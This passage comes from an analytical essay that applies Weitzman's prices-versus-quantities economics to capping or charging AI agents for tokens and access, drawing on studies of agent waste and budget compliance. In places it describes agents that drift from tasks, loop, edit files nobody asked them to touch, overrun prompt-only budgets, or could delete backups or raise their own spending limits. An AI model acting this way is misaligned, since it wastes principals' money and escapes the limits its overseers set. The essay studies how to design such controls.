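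Pizer found that the limit's advantage was never more than 10% of the gain from either policy, and concluded that avoiding a catastrophe matters much more than avoiding it efficiently. The example with the $1,000 loss gives a similar result when measured the same way. An agent with no limit would have an average net benefit of minus $726. The cap improves on this by $766 and the penalty by $750, a difference of about 2%. But no limit may be the wrong baseline for an agent. A principal who feared a $1,000 loss could decide not to use the agent, which gives zero. Compared with zero, the cap's $40 is a good deal better than the penalty's $24.

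Pizer also explains why even a strict emissions limit has to be tighter than would be necessary in most cases. The limit controls carbon dioxide, but the damage depends on temperature, and nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. The limit must therefore be low enough for the worst case, just as a tax must be high enough for it.

He showed that if the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range around three degrees, expected damage would rise gradually, much as it does with a power of two. He called this smearing. He therefore left uncertainty about the threshold's location out of the simulations, so his conclusion that prices do better in that case rests on the results for gradual damage. In the example, smearing is enough to favour a penalty when the loss is $40, but when the loss is $1,000 the edge of the range itself acts as a cliff.

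Newell and Pizer found that when harm rises steeply enough to justify a cap, it also tends to justify very strict control. In their model of greenhouse gases, any slope that favoured a cap implied that the best level of emissions was zero. The unknown-threshold cases fit this pattern, since the cap is better when it holds the agent to four million tokens and the penalty is better when use averages eight million. The known threshold at nine million does not fit, because a fairly loose cap is best there. Newell and Pizer assumed straight lines, which rule out a sudden jump in harm like that one.

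Other climate research uses the risk of a tipping point to justify a higher price, without comparing that price with a limit. In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015), the best carbon price is always higher when the model includes a possible tipping process, and it rises with the expected damage. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about tipping, it reaches $568 per ton of carbon. The $4 penalty in the example is the same kind of surcharge.

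The price stops being the better choice if the threshold is fixed and the limit-setter learns from experience. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) models someone drawing down a reserve that will collapse below an unknown level. While the reserve stays above its previous low, there is no risk and nothing to learn, because that low has already been reached without a collapse. Suppose an agent under the $4 penalty uses ten million tokens on a hard job and nothing breaks. If the threshold is the same on every job, it must be between ten and 14 million. A cap of ten million now gives an average net benefit of $70, and the best penalty gives $66. *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature* (Wiskich, 2019) found that an unknown temperature threshold leads to a long period at peak temperature, which makes sense if staying at a temperature the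 world has already reached adds no new risk.

### Harm from different resources

Money is the simplest resource. Each dollar an agent spends costs its principal a dollar, whether it is the tenth or the ten-thousandth. Weitzman noted that if an organisation can buy and sell something freely at a fixed outside price, each extra unit is worth that price to it. The harm from an agent that ignores its bill is therefore constant per dollar, d is zero, and the right penalty makes the agent count each dollar as a dollar. The harm is no longer constant when the principal can't afford the bill. For someone with $500 in the bank, it jumps when spending passes $500, and they know that threshold exactly, so a cap makes more sense for them than for a large company running the same agent.

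The harm from using shared computing capacity rises slowly at first and then very fast. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time a request takes is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. Raising use from 50% to 55% of capacity lengthens that time by about a tenth, while raising it from 90% to 95% doubles it. The server's operator can measure the load and knows roughly where delays start to rise steeply. This is close to the case of a known threshold, so a cap on total load works well.

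A single agent on a large server, by contrast, adds so little to the load that the delay it causes per token is nearly constant however much it uses, though that delay may be large if the server is already busy. Newell and Pizer make a similar point about greenhouse gases: one year's emissions are small compared with the stock already in the atmosphere, so the harm per tonne hardly changes within the year. A charge that depends on the current load would therefore work well for the individual agent.

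Harm is harder to fit to a curve for access, meaning the accounts, passwords and permissions an agent holds and any influence it gains over people who can grant more. Most permissions probably add little danger, but some could add a lot, such as one that lets an agent delete a company's backups or raise its own spending limit. Harm therefore seems more likely to jump at a threshold than rise steadily. Nobody may know which combination of permissions crosses that threshold, and the loss could be very large.

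By the reasoning above, a cap is the better choice if some level of access, such as permission to read one folder, is known to be safe. If no level is known to be safe, the example gives no reason to prefer either instrument, and the principal has to decide whether the work is worth the risk.

Capping access also has a practical advantage over charging for it. Weitzman pointed out that a price is at a disadvantage when an activity is hard to measure on a continuous scale but easy to check against a standard. His example was an open-pit mine, where nobody can record how much pollutant seeps into the ground but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. An agent's influence is similarly hard to measure, but software can check whether the agent holds a particular password.

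A cap on tokens would be a poor substitute for a cap on access, for the reason Pizer gave about carbon dioxide and temperature. An agent with the wrong permission could delete the backups using only a few thousand tokens. A token cap low enough to prevent that would also prevent nearly all useful work.

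## When an agent wants more than its work is worth

When an agent under a penalty uses more tokens on a hard job, the extra work is a gain in Weitzman's model. This is reasonable for a polluting firm. If cutting emissions is unexpectedly expensive for a power station, letting it emit more saves equipment, fuel and labour that society could use for something else. An agent's demand for tokens is weaker evidence that the extra use is worthwhile. The job may be hard, but the agent may also be repeating a failed step, have drifted from its task, or be pursuing something its principal doesn't value.

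In August 2026, Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had spent $1,000 on an AI coding agent over one weekend. Jenkins blamed part of the bill, without saying how much, on agents drifting from the original task and making mistakes. He said users encourage the drift by letting an agent keep exploring an idea.

### Harm that moves with demand

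Weitzman assumed that the demand shock and the limit-setter's error about harm are unrelated, because they are likely to have different causes. In his air pollution example, the cost of cleaner air depends on technology and its benefit depends on the weather. With an AI agent, one cause can easily affect both. A confusing instruction, for instance, can increase both the agent's demand for tokens and the risk of damage from each one.

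A footnote in the 1974 paper gives the formula for this case. Let η (eta) be the harm shock, the amount by which marginal harm turns out higher or lower than expected. In terms of resource use, the advantage of prices becomes

Δ = σ²(b − d)/(2b²) − cov(θ, η)/b

The covariance, cov(θ, η), is the average of θ times η, and it is positive when the two tend to be high together. The new term arises because, under a penalty, a demand shock changes the agent's use by θ/b. Each of those units does η more harm than expected, so the extra harm is θη/b, which averages cov(θ, η)/b. Under a fixed quantity, use doesn't respond to θ, and the errors about harm average out. The covariance doesn't change the best penalty or the best quantity.

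In the example with slowly rising harm, suppose that marginal harm is a dollar higher than expected on hard jobs and a dollar lower on easy ones. The covariance is then 2, and the penalty goes from $1.50 better than the cap to 50 cents worse. The table also shows the reverse case.

| Harm shock on hard jobs / easy jobs ($) | Fixed quantity of 8 million ($) | Penalty of $4 ($) | Ideal ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
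| 0 / 0 | 40.00 | 41.50 | 41.60 |
| +1 / −1 | 40.00 | 39.50 | 40.40 |
| −1 / +1 | 40.00 | 43.50 | 43.60 |

In the second row, the hard job is worth more but also does more damage, so ideal use varies only between 7.2 and 8.8 million tokens. Under the penalty, actual use still varies between 6 and 10 million.

Economists paid little attention to the footnote at first. In *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, Stavins (1996) noted that for two decades they had generally treated uncertainty about harm as irrelevant to the choice of instrument. He found that, with plausible figures, correlation can reverse a recommendation for a price into one for a quantity, and that the opposite reversal seems less likely. The example shows the same asymmetry, though other slopes would give other figures. When harm rises slowly, a harm shock of 75 cents that moves with demand is enough to cancel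 the penalty's advantage. When harm rises quickly, at 2 + 3r, it takes a $2 shock that moves against demand to cancel the fixed quantity's advantage.

Climate economists have since applied the idea to carbon. A new technology that makes it cheaper to cut emissions now will probably make it cheaper later too. Future governments will then allow less carbon into the atmosphere, so a tonne emitted today will do less damage. The cost of cutting a tonne and the damage avoided by cutting it fall together, which strengthens the case for a cap.

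Correlation also qualifies the simplest argument for a penalty, that a single charge is exactly right when every unit does the same harm. Stranlund (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies*, showed that with correlated shocks, constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be the best policy. Suppose each million tokens does $5 of harm on a hard job and $3 on an easy one, regardless of how many the agent uses. A $4 penalty then does no better than a fixed quantity of eight million, since both differ from the ideal amount by a million tokens on every job. But a $4 penalty can be ideal even when harm per million tokens rises with use. If it rises at the slow rate but starts 50 cents lower on hard jobs and 50 cents higher on easy ones, the last million tokens does $4 of harm on both, which matches the penalty.

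Whoever sets a limit may not know whether demand and harm rise together or move in opposite directions. Kang's earlier argument for ceilings rests on this uncertainty, and knowing the direction changes the result. Kang's main example is vaccination. Paying people to get vaccinated works badly if the most eager already take other precautions, because the payment then attracts people whose vaccination does little to protect others. It works well if the most eager are also the most likely to spread the disease. Similarly, for a harmful good, a uniform tax can be the best policy if the regulator knows that heavy users do less harm per unit. If heavy users do more harm per unit, a ceiling still gives the better guarantee.

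### Demand that is worth nothing

Worthless demand is a case of correlated harm. The demand shock is θ = u + w, where u reflects the real value of extra work and w does not. The agent overrates further work when w is positive and gives up on work that was still worth doing when w is negative.

Only the unpredictable part of the agent's error matters here. If an agent always overrated tokens by $2 per million, the limit-setter could add $2 to the charge and get the use it wanted. The problem arises when the agent misjudges the value of tokens on some jobs but not others, because the same charge applies to all of them.

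When w is positive, each million tokens yields w dollars less than the agent believes. For the principal, this has the same effect as w dollars of extra harm, so w takes the place of η in the formula. If u and w are independent, the covariance of w with θ is simply the variance of w. Writing U for the variance of the useful part and W for that of the worthless part,

Δ = [U(b − d) − W(b + d)]/(2b²)

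The penalty is better only if U(b − d) is greater than W(b + d). In the case of slowly rising harm, where b is 1 and d is 0.25, the penalty loses its advantage once W exceeds 37.5% of the total variance. In general, the limit is (b − d)/(2b), which is never more than half. So if most of the variation in an agent's demand is worthless, a fixed quantity is better even when the harm per token is constant.

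The next table takes four equally likely jobs, with u and w each at +2 or −2, so that half the variance is worthless.

| Useful part, u ($) | Worthless part, w ($) | Use under a $4 penalty (millions) | Net benefit with penalty ($) | Net benefit with a cap of 8 million ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 12 | 54 | 56 |
| +2 | −2 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| −2 | +2 | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| −2 | −2 | 4 | 22 | 24 |

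The penalty averages $39 and the cap $40. Under the penalty, two of the jobs get the same eight million tokens even though they warrant different amounts of work, because the agent's errors cancel out the difference. On the other two jobs, the errors exaggerate the difference.

An agent that pursues something its principal doesn't want may cause damage as well as waste tokens. For example, it might drift from fixing a program to changing files that nobody asked it to touch. If each dollar of worthless demand also causes 50 cents of additional damage, the covariance is 50% larger, and the penalty loses its advantage over a cap when worthless demand accounts for 25% of the variance instead of 37.5%.

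Weitzman observed that private companies almost never allocate resources internally by setting a price and letting each division buy what it wants. Ford and General Motors had tried this on a small scale about a decade before he wrote, then gone back to ordinary planning. He conceded that the effects of one division on another might explain this. Part of the explanation may also be that a division's wish for more resources is a poor guide to what they are worth to the company. A principal faces a similar problem when deciding how far to trust an agent's demand.

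### An agent that checks and an agent that retries

Suppose two programming agents have each used eight million tokens and want more. One has finished a difficult change and wants to test and reread it. The other has been sending the same failing command for an hour.

The first agent's extra tokens have real value, and they may also reduce harm, because an agent that tests its changes is less likely to leave something broken. High demand then goes with low harm per token, as in the last row of the first table, where the penalty's advantage over the fixed quantity grows from $1.50 to $3.50. A cap is especially harmful here because checking tends to come last. In the small test-fixing job described earlier, the second test run was the agent's last action before its closing message, so a cap that cut the job short would have left the edit untested.

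How much this argument supports a penalty depends on the kind of harm. Careful checking makes an agent less likely to delete the wrong files, but it puts as much load on a shared server as any other use of the same tokens. If the limit exists to protect the server, extra checking adds load without reducing the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

The penalty works worse for the second agent than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the agent's demand falls at the usual rate as it uses more. In a retry loop, demand may hardly fall at all, since the next attempt looks as promising as the last. Suppose the agent got stuck after five million tokens and has since valued every further million at $6. A penalty of $4 per million tokens would never stop it. A penalty above $6 would, but it would also hold an average job to less than six million tokens when eight million would be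 best. A cap of eight million would end the loop after three million wasted tokens without restricting the average job.

However, repetition isn't always a sign of a loop. If a server is down for a minute, the fourth identical request may succeed. A program with an intermittent fault may need many runs of one test before the fault appears. A principal therefore cannot tell which of the two agents it has from the amount the agent uses.

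### What a principal could measure

The regulator in Kang's model sees only how much each person consumes, and no schedule of charges can make people reveal how much harm they do. An agent's principal can see much more, because the software around the agent can record every tool call and its result. The agent's reasoning is harder to get. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, had the full reasoning from Kimi K3, summaries of the reasoning from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no reasoning from the Claude models.

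They used a language model to find text in the records that could be removed without losing useful work: restated information, repeated lookups, padding, and detours that led nowhere. They counted detours separately from strict waste, because an approach can be reasonable to try and still fail. A principal applying the formula should likewise count a sensible dead end as useful demand. Otherwise it will overestimate the worthless part of demand and choose a cap too readily.

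To check the marks, Zeng and colleagues deleted the strict waste from the earlier part of a Kimi K3 run and let the agent continue. This did not change the share of programming problems solved, whether they intervened a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. On a set of general tool-use tasks, deleting nearly half of what the model had written in its first turn cut the share solved from 75% to 66%, while later deletions made little difference. On the programming problems, deleting the marked text significantly changed the agent's next action in 3% of turns, compared with 25% when they deleted all the earlier reasoning.

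The test shows that later steps didn't need the deleted text, but not that the model would have reached the same point without writing it, so the true waste may be smaller. The test also measures the amount of waste, but the choice between a penalty and a cap depends on how much that amount varies. An agent that pads every job by the same amount is wasteful but predictable. Zeng and colleagues found that waste varied more across tasks and agent settings than across models, which suggests that a principal can't rely on one figure per model.

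A principal could estimate the variances by running each job in a sample several times with no binding cap. Differences between runs of the same job are mostly worthless variation, since the job is worth the same each time, while differences between the averages for different jobs are at least partly useful. In the model, each kind of variation makes up the same share of the variance in tokens used as of the variance in demand. Suppose job averages have a standard deviation of two million tokens, and runs of the same job have one of 1.5 million. The variances are 4 and 2.25, so the worthless share is 36%, just below the 37.5% at which the penalty stops doing better than the cap.

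That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some jobs may send the agent into a loop every time, and the method would count the extra tokens as useful. One run may also use more tokens because it found a second fault that the others missed, and the method would count those tokens as waste. Looking at results as well as tokens would help separate these cases. If the longer runs of a job pass more hidden tests, or people reverse fewer of the agent's changes afterwards, the extra tokens were probably useful. The comparison should use runs of the same job, because difficult jobs produce more mistakes however carefully the agent works.

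Retry loops leave a clearer trace of identical tool calls with nothing changed in between. Rerunning a test after an edit doesn't count, because the program is different. Software can look for this pattern as the agent works and stop the run, as long as it allows a few retries for temporary faults.

Stopping loops this way also strengthens the case for a penalty, because the remaining demand is a more reliable guide to what the work is worth. In the example with four jobs, W is 4 and a cap is better by $1. If detection halved that variance, the penalty would be better by 25 cents.

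## Whether a trained agent responds to a price as a firm does

Weitzman's model assumes that an agent facing a penalty keeps using tokens until the next one is worth no more than the charge. A firm does this to protect its profits, but an AI agent's response depends on its training and prompt. In experiments so far, agents have responded to penalties, but unevenly.

### The cost of an uncertain response

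Weitzman's footnote on uncertain slopes also gives the cost of not knowing how strongly producers will respond to a price. In the running example, an agent that pays $4 per million tokens should use an extra million for every dollar by which further work is worth more than expected. Suppose it uses g million instead, where g averages 1 but varies from job to job with variance δ² (delta squared). The advantage of prices is then

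Δ = σ²[b − d(1 + δ²)]/(2b²)

The new factor multiplies only the harm term. Marginal harm rises with use, so when an agent responds twice as strongly as expected, the harm in excess of the charge quadruples. The reduction in excess harm on jobs with a weak response is too small to offset this. If marginal harm rises slowly, with b = 1 and d = 0.25, a cap is better once δ² exceeds 3. Only a very erratic agent would reach that point, such as one that doesn't respond at all on three jobs out of four and responds four times as strongly as expected on the fourth.

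The footnote assumes, however, that producers know their own business. In that case, an agent responds strongly because extra tokens really do keep their value for longer on that job. A trained agent may instead respond strongly because it has a poor sense of when to stop. If marginal benefit always falls by a dollar per million tokens and the variation in g is simply error, the formula becomes

Δ = σ²[2b − (b + d)(1 + δ²)]/(2b²)

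and a cap is better once δ² exceeds 0.6.

| Variance of the response (δ²) | Penalty's advantage if the response reflects the value of the work ($) | Penalty's advantage if the variation is error ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −6.00 |

An agent can also misjudge the charge itself, which has the same effect as worthless demand. If the agent treats a $4 charge as $2.45 on half its jobs and $5.55 on the other half, the penalty's $1.50 advantage disappears.

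A principal could estimate the response by running the same jobs at several charges. When the charge rises from $4 to $5, use should fall by a million tokens on each job, and the variance of the actual falls is an estimate of δ². The principal would need to average several runs of each job at each charge, because use varies between runs even when the charge is the same.

### The price hidden in a cap

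A cap on a resource implies a price, called the shadow price, which is the gain that one more unit would bring. It is zero if the cap doesn't bind. On an average job, a cap of eight million tokens has a shadow price of $4 per million, so an agent charged $4 per million would stop at eight million without a cap. The same cap has a shadow price of $6 on a hard job and $2 on an easy one. A penalty would keep the price the same across jobs and let the agent's use vary, whereas a cap fixes use.

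Mathematicians call the shadow price a Lagrange multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* when a penalty equal to the multiplier gives the same solution as the limit. The problem has to be convex, which for an agent means that each extra token adds no more benefit than the one before and does at least as much harm. The developer also has to know the multiplier, and rarely does before training.

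A developer can find the right penalty by adjusting it during training. The penalty starts at zero, rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls when the model has room to spare. Ramirez and colleagues compared this method with fixed penalties on a small classification task in which the model had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target; 14 fell well short and six overshot to 75% or more. The adjusted penalty hit the target at 15 of 20 step sizes. At the target it reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest. The researchers concede that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked.

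This comparison starts from a target and looks for the penalty that reaches it. A principal who knows the harm per token can instead set the charge equal to that harm and accept whatever use follows, so missing a particular level of use is not an error. Ramirez and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend penalties for things a developer merely wants to discourage, or for which there is no clear threshold, and limits for requirements that are not negotiable. By that test, a penalty mostly suits a large company's token bill, while a limit suits the requirement that an agent stay away from the backups.

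They also argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning, while raising a limit visibly relaxes it. For example, if a language model should never give an unsafe answer, training with a penalty may still let it give a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, and nobody has to announce the trade. Weitzman's formula leaves out accountability, which matters most to principals who answer to someone else, such as a regulator or a client.

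### Where no penalty can replace a cap

Without convexity, there may be no penalty that has the same effect as a limit. Ramirez and colleagues show this with an example in which a model minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. Here cos x can stand for the error left in the work and sin x for the resource used. If the limit is 0.5, the model does best by using exactly 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.87.

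If a charge of c per unit replaces the limit, the model minimises cos x + c sin x. If c is below 1, it uses the whole unit and has no error. If c is above 1, it uses nothing and has an error of 1. At c = 1, the two choices give the same total. No value of c makes it use 0.5. Even when c is set to the Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58, using 0.5 gives the highest total of any amount. The first part of the resource hardly reduces the error and the later part reduces it a lot, so an intermediate amount is never the best choice.

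Weitzman excluded this case by assuming that marginal benefit falls with use, but Ramirez and colleagues treat it as the usual situation in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Agents probably fall between the two. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy levels off in expensive runs, which fits Weitzman's assumption, but many individual jobs are worth nothing until they are finished.

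Suppose a job needs eight million tokens and is worth $50 when complete but nothing before then. Ignoring the purchase price of the tokens, an agent facing a charge below $6.25 per million buys all eight million, and above that it buys none. No charge makes it buy five million, but an unfinished job would be worth nothing anyway. A cap of five million, however, can lead an agent that doesn't know how long the job is to use all five million and produce nothing. If harm per token rises slowly with use, those tokens do about $13 of damage. Finishing the job would have done $24 of damage, for a net gain of $26.

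A penalty can still make the agent turn down a worthwhile job. A charge of $4 per million tokens equals the harm from the last million, but the agent pays it on all eight million, for a total of $32. It would therefore refuse a job worth $28, even though the total harm is $24. For this job the right charge is the average harm, $3 per million.

The result of the cosine example also changes if the limit applies to the average of many jobs. The model can then use a full unit on half the jobs and nothing on the rest. Its average use is 0.5 and its average error is 0.5, compared with 0.87 if it uses 0.5 on every job. A charge of 1 allows exactly this mixture. Non-convexity is therefore an argument against penalties only when the limit applies to each job separately, as it does for a network that has to fit on one phone. A principal who runs thousands of jobs often cares mainly about the total.

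### A penalty in place of a limit

Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, trained a controller to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The software prevented the controller from intervening more than 40 times in a simulated day, and the controller's inputs included the number of interventions remaining. In one test, the researchers replaced the limit with a small penalty in the training reward for each intervention and removed the remaining budget from the controller's inputs.

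| | Limit of 40 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per day | 40.0 | 82.6 |
| Time with blood glucose in the target range | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| Overall score | −28.3 | −29.0 |

The penalised controller intervened more than twice as often as the capped one and got a result 6.2% better. Mguni and colleagues conclude that a budget belongs in the agent's set of available actions, not in its reward. They note that each extra percentage point of time in range took 7.6 more interventions, 17 times the average per point under the limit. But comparing a marginal figure with an average shows only that returns diminish, not that 40 was the right limit.

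The overall score, which subtracts a small amount for interventions, is a fairer basis for comparison, and the two versions almost tie on it. The version with the limit scores 0.7 higher, but the standard deviation across five training runs of that version was 1.2. The test used one training run, one simulated patient and one size of penalty, and a larger penalty would presumably have led to fewer interventions. The test still shows how far actual use can be from the intended amount when a developer sets a penalty without knowing how the agent will respond.

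An adjusting penalty is meant to solve that problem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, used one to shorten the reasoning of small language models on mathematics problems. The reward for each answer was

reward = r − λ × max(L − B, 0)/B

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length in tokens and B is the budget. After each batch of answers, the training program raised λ if the average length exceeded B and lowered it towards zero otherwise. It also kept λ low enough for a long correct answer to score more than a short wrong one.

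The charge applies only to tokens above the budget because an ordinary charge on every token made the model collapse, early in training, into extremely short, useless answers. A firm cuts back when a price is temporarily too high and recovers when the price falls, but a model in training can lose the ability to do the work. A penalty that is briefly too high can therefore do more lasting damage than Weitzman's model allows for.

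With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model solved 50.3% of the problems on average across four tests and used 2,462 tokens per answer. Before this training, it had solved 51.1% with 5,176 tokens. Another method, which used a fixed penalty, solved 47.2% with 3,277 tokens. The average length stayed close to the budget during training but always exceeded it in the tests, by 23% for a budget of 2,000 and by 64% for a budget of 1,000. The test problems were different from the training problems, and the model could write about 32,000 tokens in the tests, compared with 4,000 in training. The penalty also stops adjusting when training ends, so nothing corrects a model that uses too much after that.

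### Limits on the average and limits on every run

Liu and colleagues limited the average length so that difficult problems could take more tokens than easy ones. The model with the 2,000-token budget used 1,556 tokens per answer on one test and 3,976 on a harder one. If a principal in the running example similarly limited average use to eight million tokens, and the agent responded perfectly, the adjusting penalty would settle at $4. The agent would then use ten million tokens on a hard job and six million on an easy one.

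The $4 penalty gives the same result. An average limit therefore works like a cap on the total and like a penalty on each job, and it is better than a fixed quantity for each job exactly when a penalty would be. If every token does the same harm, only the total matters and an average limit is enough. But if a server fails at nine million tokens, an average limit of eight million doesn't protect it from a job that uses ten million.

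An average can also hide overruns on small budgets. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that an agent trained on a mixture of budgets could exceed the tight ones and offset this by underspending on the generous ones. Their method therefore learns a separate penalty price for each budget size.

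They trained agents built on two small versions of the Qwen3.5 model. The agents completed requests in simulated phone apps by writing programs, or followed instructions in a simple text-based world. At every turn, the software showed the agent its total budget and the amount left, counted in tokens, tool calls or turns. The researchers compared eleven ways of scoring the training runs. The table lists six of them, with the average gap in percentage points between each method's share of tasks solved within budget and the best method's.

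| Training rule | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Learned price for going over, plus a charge for the size of the overrun | 2.92 |
| No reward for any run that goes over | 3.33 |
| Charge on all use, from the first action | 3.75 |
| Reward of −1 for any run that goes over | 6.00 |
| Learned price for going over, regardless of the size of the overrun | 7.46 |
| Run stopped at the budget | 7.56 |

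Stopping each run at the budget, as a hard cap does, was one of the worst ways to teach an agent to stay within a budget. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to the agent losing the chance to learn from actions past the limit. The result isn't evidence against caps in deployment, because the measure includes only tasks solved within the budget, which a cap would allow.

The charge on all use is closest to a resource penalty, and it did nearly as well as the best rules. But it isn't a clean test of how agents respond to prices, because the charge depended on the share of the budget used, so doubling the stated budget halved the price of each token. None of the three experiments measured how an agent's use changed when it was told different prices, so they give no estimate of δ². Lamb and colleagues also used only small models and one training seed for each setting.

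Some of what the agents learned resembles the behaviour of a firm. When turns were scarce, the agents did more in each one, making about 1.9 tool calls per turn on a budget of ten turns and 1.5 to 1.6 on a budget of 32. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per turn whatever its budget. But when the budget limited the tool calls themselves, the trained agents made nearly the same number whether it was tight or generous, and task difficulty affected the number much more.

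No training rule made the agents stay within budget every time. The reward of −1 generally came closest, but with it the agent left unfinished some tasks that it could have completed within budget. In the insulin experiment, by contrast, the controller stayed within its limit of 40 interventions on every simulated day because the software gave it no way to exceed that limit.

### Dividing one budget among several problems

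A firm with a fixed budget does best when the last dollar brings the same gain wherever it is spent. That gain is the shadow price of the budget. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested in *R³-Bench* whether language models can divide a budget this way. They gave each model sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with a single budget for each set. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model used on such sets when it had no limit. It limited tokens in tests where the model only wrote answers, and actions in tests where the model could run commands.

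The researchers also ran each model on every problem separately, with budgets of different sizes, and used the results to work out in hindsight the best way to divide the shared budget. This division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting. The two tied in the remaining case, Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematics with tools and the tight budget. Without tools, the best division produced an average of 1.16 more correct answers out of six.

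Some gap is inevitable, because no model can know in advance which problems it will solve. Another result is harder to excuse. At the looser budget and without tools, an equal split of tokens beat the model's own division for several of the six main models (three according to the abstract, four according to the results section). The comparison favours the equal split, though, because it counts a problem as solved if any one of the separate attempts succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

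Without tools, the models seem to have spent tokens according to the order of the problems, even though the researchers had shuffled them. Every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets. At the tight budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the tokens that the researchers could attribute to a particular problem.

A per-token penalty is simpler for an agent to handle than a shared cap, because the agent can decide about each problem separately instead of comparing it with the other five. If the charge equals the shadow price, the result should be the same. Wang and colleagues didn't test a penalty, and one of their findings suggests that it might not help much. With tools and the looser budget, the most common failure for four of the six models was to stop partway through a problem that the same model had solved on its own. A charge would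 give such an agent another reason to stop early.

Wang and colleagues required three models with tools and the tight budget to attempt every problem once before using budget for a second step on any of them. All three models then solved more programming problems, but the results for mathematics and abstract reasoning were mixed. They suggest that programming benefits because running a test shows which problem deserves more work. An agent needs the same information to judge what its next token is worth, whether it faces a penalty or a cap.

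### A budget that exists only in the prompt

If a principal writes "use at most eight million tokens" in an agent's instructions but doesn't enforce it, the limit isn't a quantity in Weitzman's sense, because the agent may treat it as one consideration among several.

Before additional training, the agents that Lamb and colleagues tested kept to budgets poorly, even though the software reported the remaining amount at every turn. Across the range of token budgets, the larger agent stayed within its allowance in fewer than half of its runs. With a budget of 36 turns, it solved 37% of tasks within budget, and the smaller agent solved 19%. Training on task success alone improved the results, but the agents still complied poorly with their budgets.

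Ye and Tan cite a study of a method called TALE, which found that language models often exceed a stated budget when it is tight. So a stated budget is least reliable when it is far below what the agent would otherwise use, which is when a cap matters most.

Such overruns are not always harmful. In the running example with slowly rising harm, the ideal amount on a hard job is 9.6 million tokens, so an agent would be right to exceed a stated budget of eight million by 1.6 million on hard jobs only. But the principal has no way to confine the overruns to those jobs, and an agent stuck in a loop can ignore the budget just as easily.

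The danger is greater when harm jumps at a threshold. In the example where something breaks at nine million tokens and causes a $40 loss, an enforced cap was $6 better than the best penalty. If the limit is only in the prompt and the agent sometimes goes a million tokens over, each overrun loses about $37.50 on average, after subtracting the value of the extra work. Overruns on 16% of jobs would therefore erase the cap's advantage. The larger untrained agent went over its token budgets far more often than that, though not necessarily by as much.

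Ye and Tan propose limits that work from outside the agent and end a run as soon as it uses up any one of its budgets. They report that, in a test on tasks that an agent revises repeatedly, these limits cut token use by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525.

Telling the agent about an enforced cap is still worthwhile. Lamb and colleagues found that agents trained with stated budgets solved more tasks within them than agents trained on success alone, and the advantage held for budget sizes not used in training. Knowing the cap also helps with all-or-nothing jobs, because an agent that has five million tokens and expects a job to need eight million can decline it before using any.

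## Many agents, shared budgets and identical copies

Companies often run many agents at once on the same servers, so whoever limits total use also has to divide the tokens among the agents. A single price per token does this well because agents with hard jobs buy more tokens and agents with easy jobs buy fewer, even if the limit-setter can't tell which is which. Separate fixed quotas can't do this because the limit-setter chooses them before anyone knows which jobs are hard.

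### One price for many agents

Weitzman extended his model to many producers whose outputs add up. Suppose n agents share the work that a single agent did in the example with steeply rising harm. Marginal harm is 2 + 3R, where R is the agents' total use in millions of tokens. Each agent has its own demand shock θ, again +2 or −2, and a marginal benefit of 12 + θ − nr, where r is its own use. The factor n keeps the total work the same, so ten agents using 100,000 tokens each produce as much as one agent using a million.

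With ten agents, the best separate quota is 250,000 tokens per agent, or 2.5 million in total. Under a penalty of $9.50 per million tokens, an agent with a hard job uses 450,000 tokens and an agent with an easy job uses 50,000.

In general, a shock of θ makes an agent under the penalty use θ/(nb) more tokens than its quota would allow. As in the case of one agent, those tokens are worth on average θ/2 more than the charge, so the gain is θ²/(2nb) for each agent. Added up over n agents, this averages σ²/(2b), however many there are. The harm depends only on total use, which changes by the average of the agents' shocks divided by b. Many of the shocks cancel in that average unless the agents tend to have the same ones. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two agents' shocks, which is 1 when they always coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, the variance of the average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].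 The advantage of prices over separate quotas is therefore

Δ = σ²/(2b) − [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]dσ²/(2b²)

With one agent, or with a correlation of 1, this is the original formula. With steep harm, the penalty's advantage over quotas is 2 − 6[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] dollars. If the shocks are independent, the penalty is $4 worse than a quota for one agent, equally good for three, and $1.40 better for ten. If the correlation is 0.2, the penalty is better only with more than six agents. If the correlation is b/d or more, here one third, quotas are at least as good for any number of agents.

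Statisticians call n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) the effective number of independent agents. The term in square brackets in the formula is one divided by that number. The penalty is better than separate quotas when the effective number exceeds d/b, which is 3 in the example.

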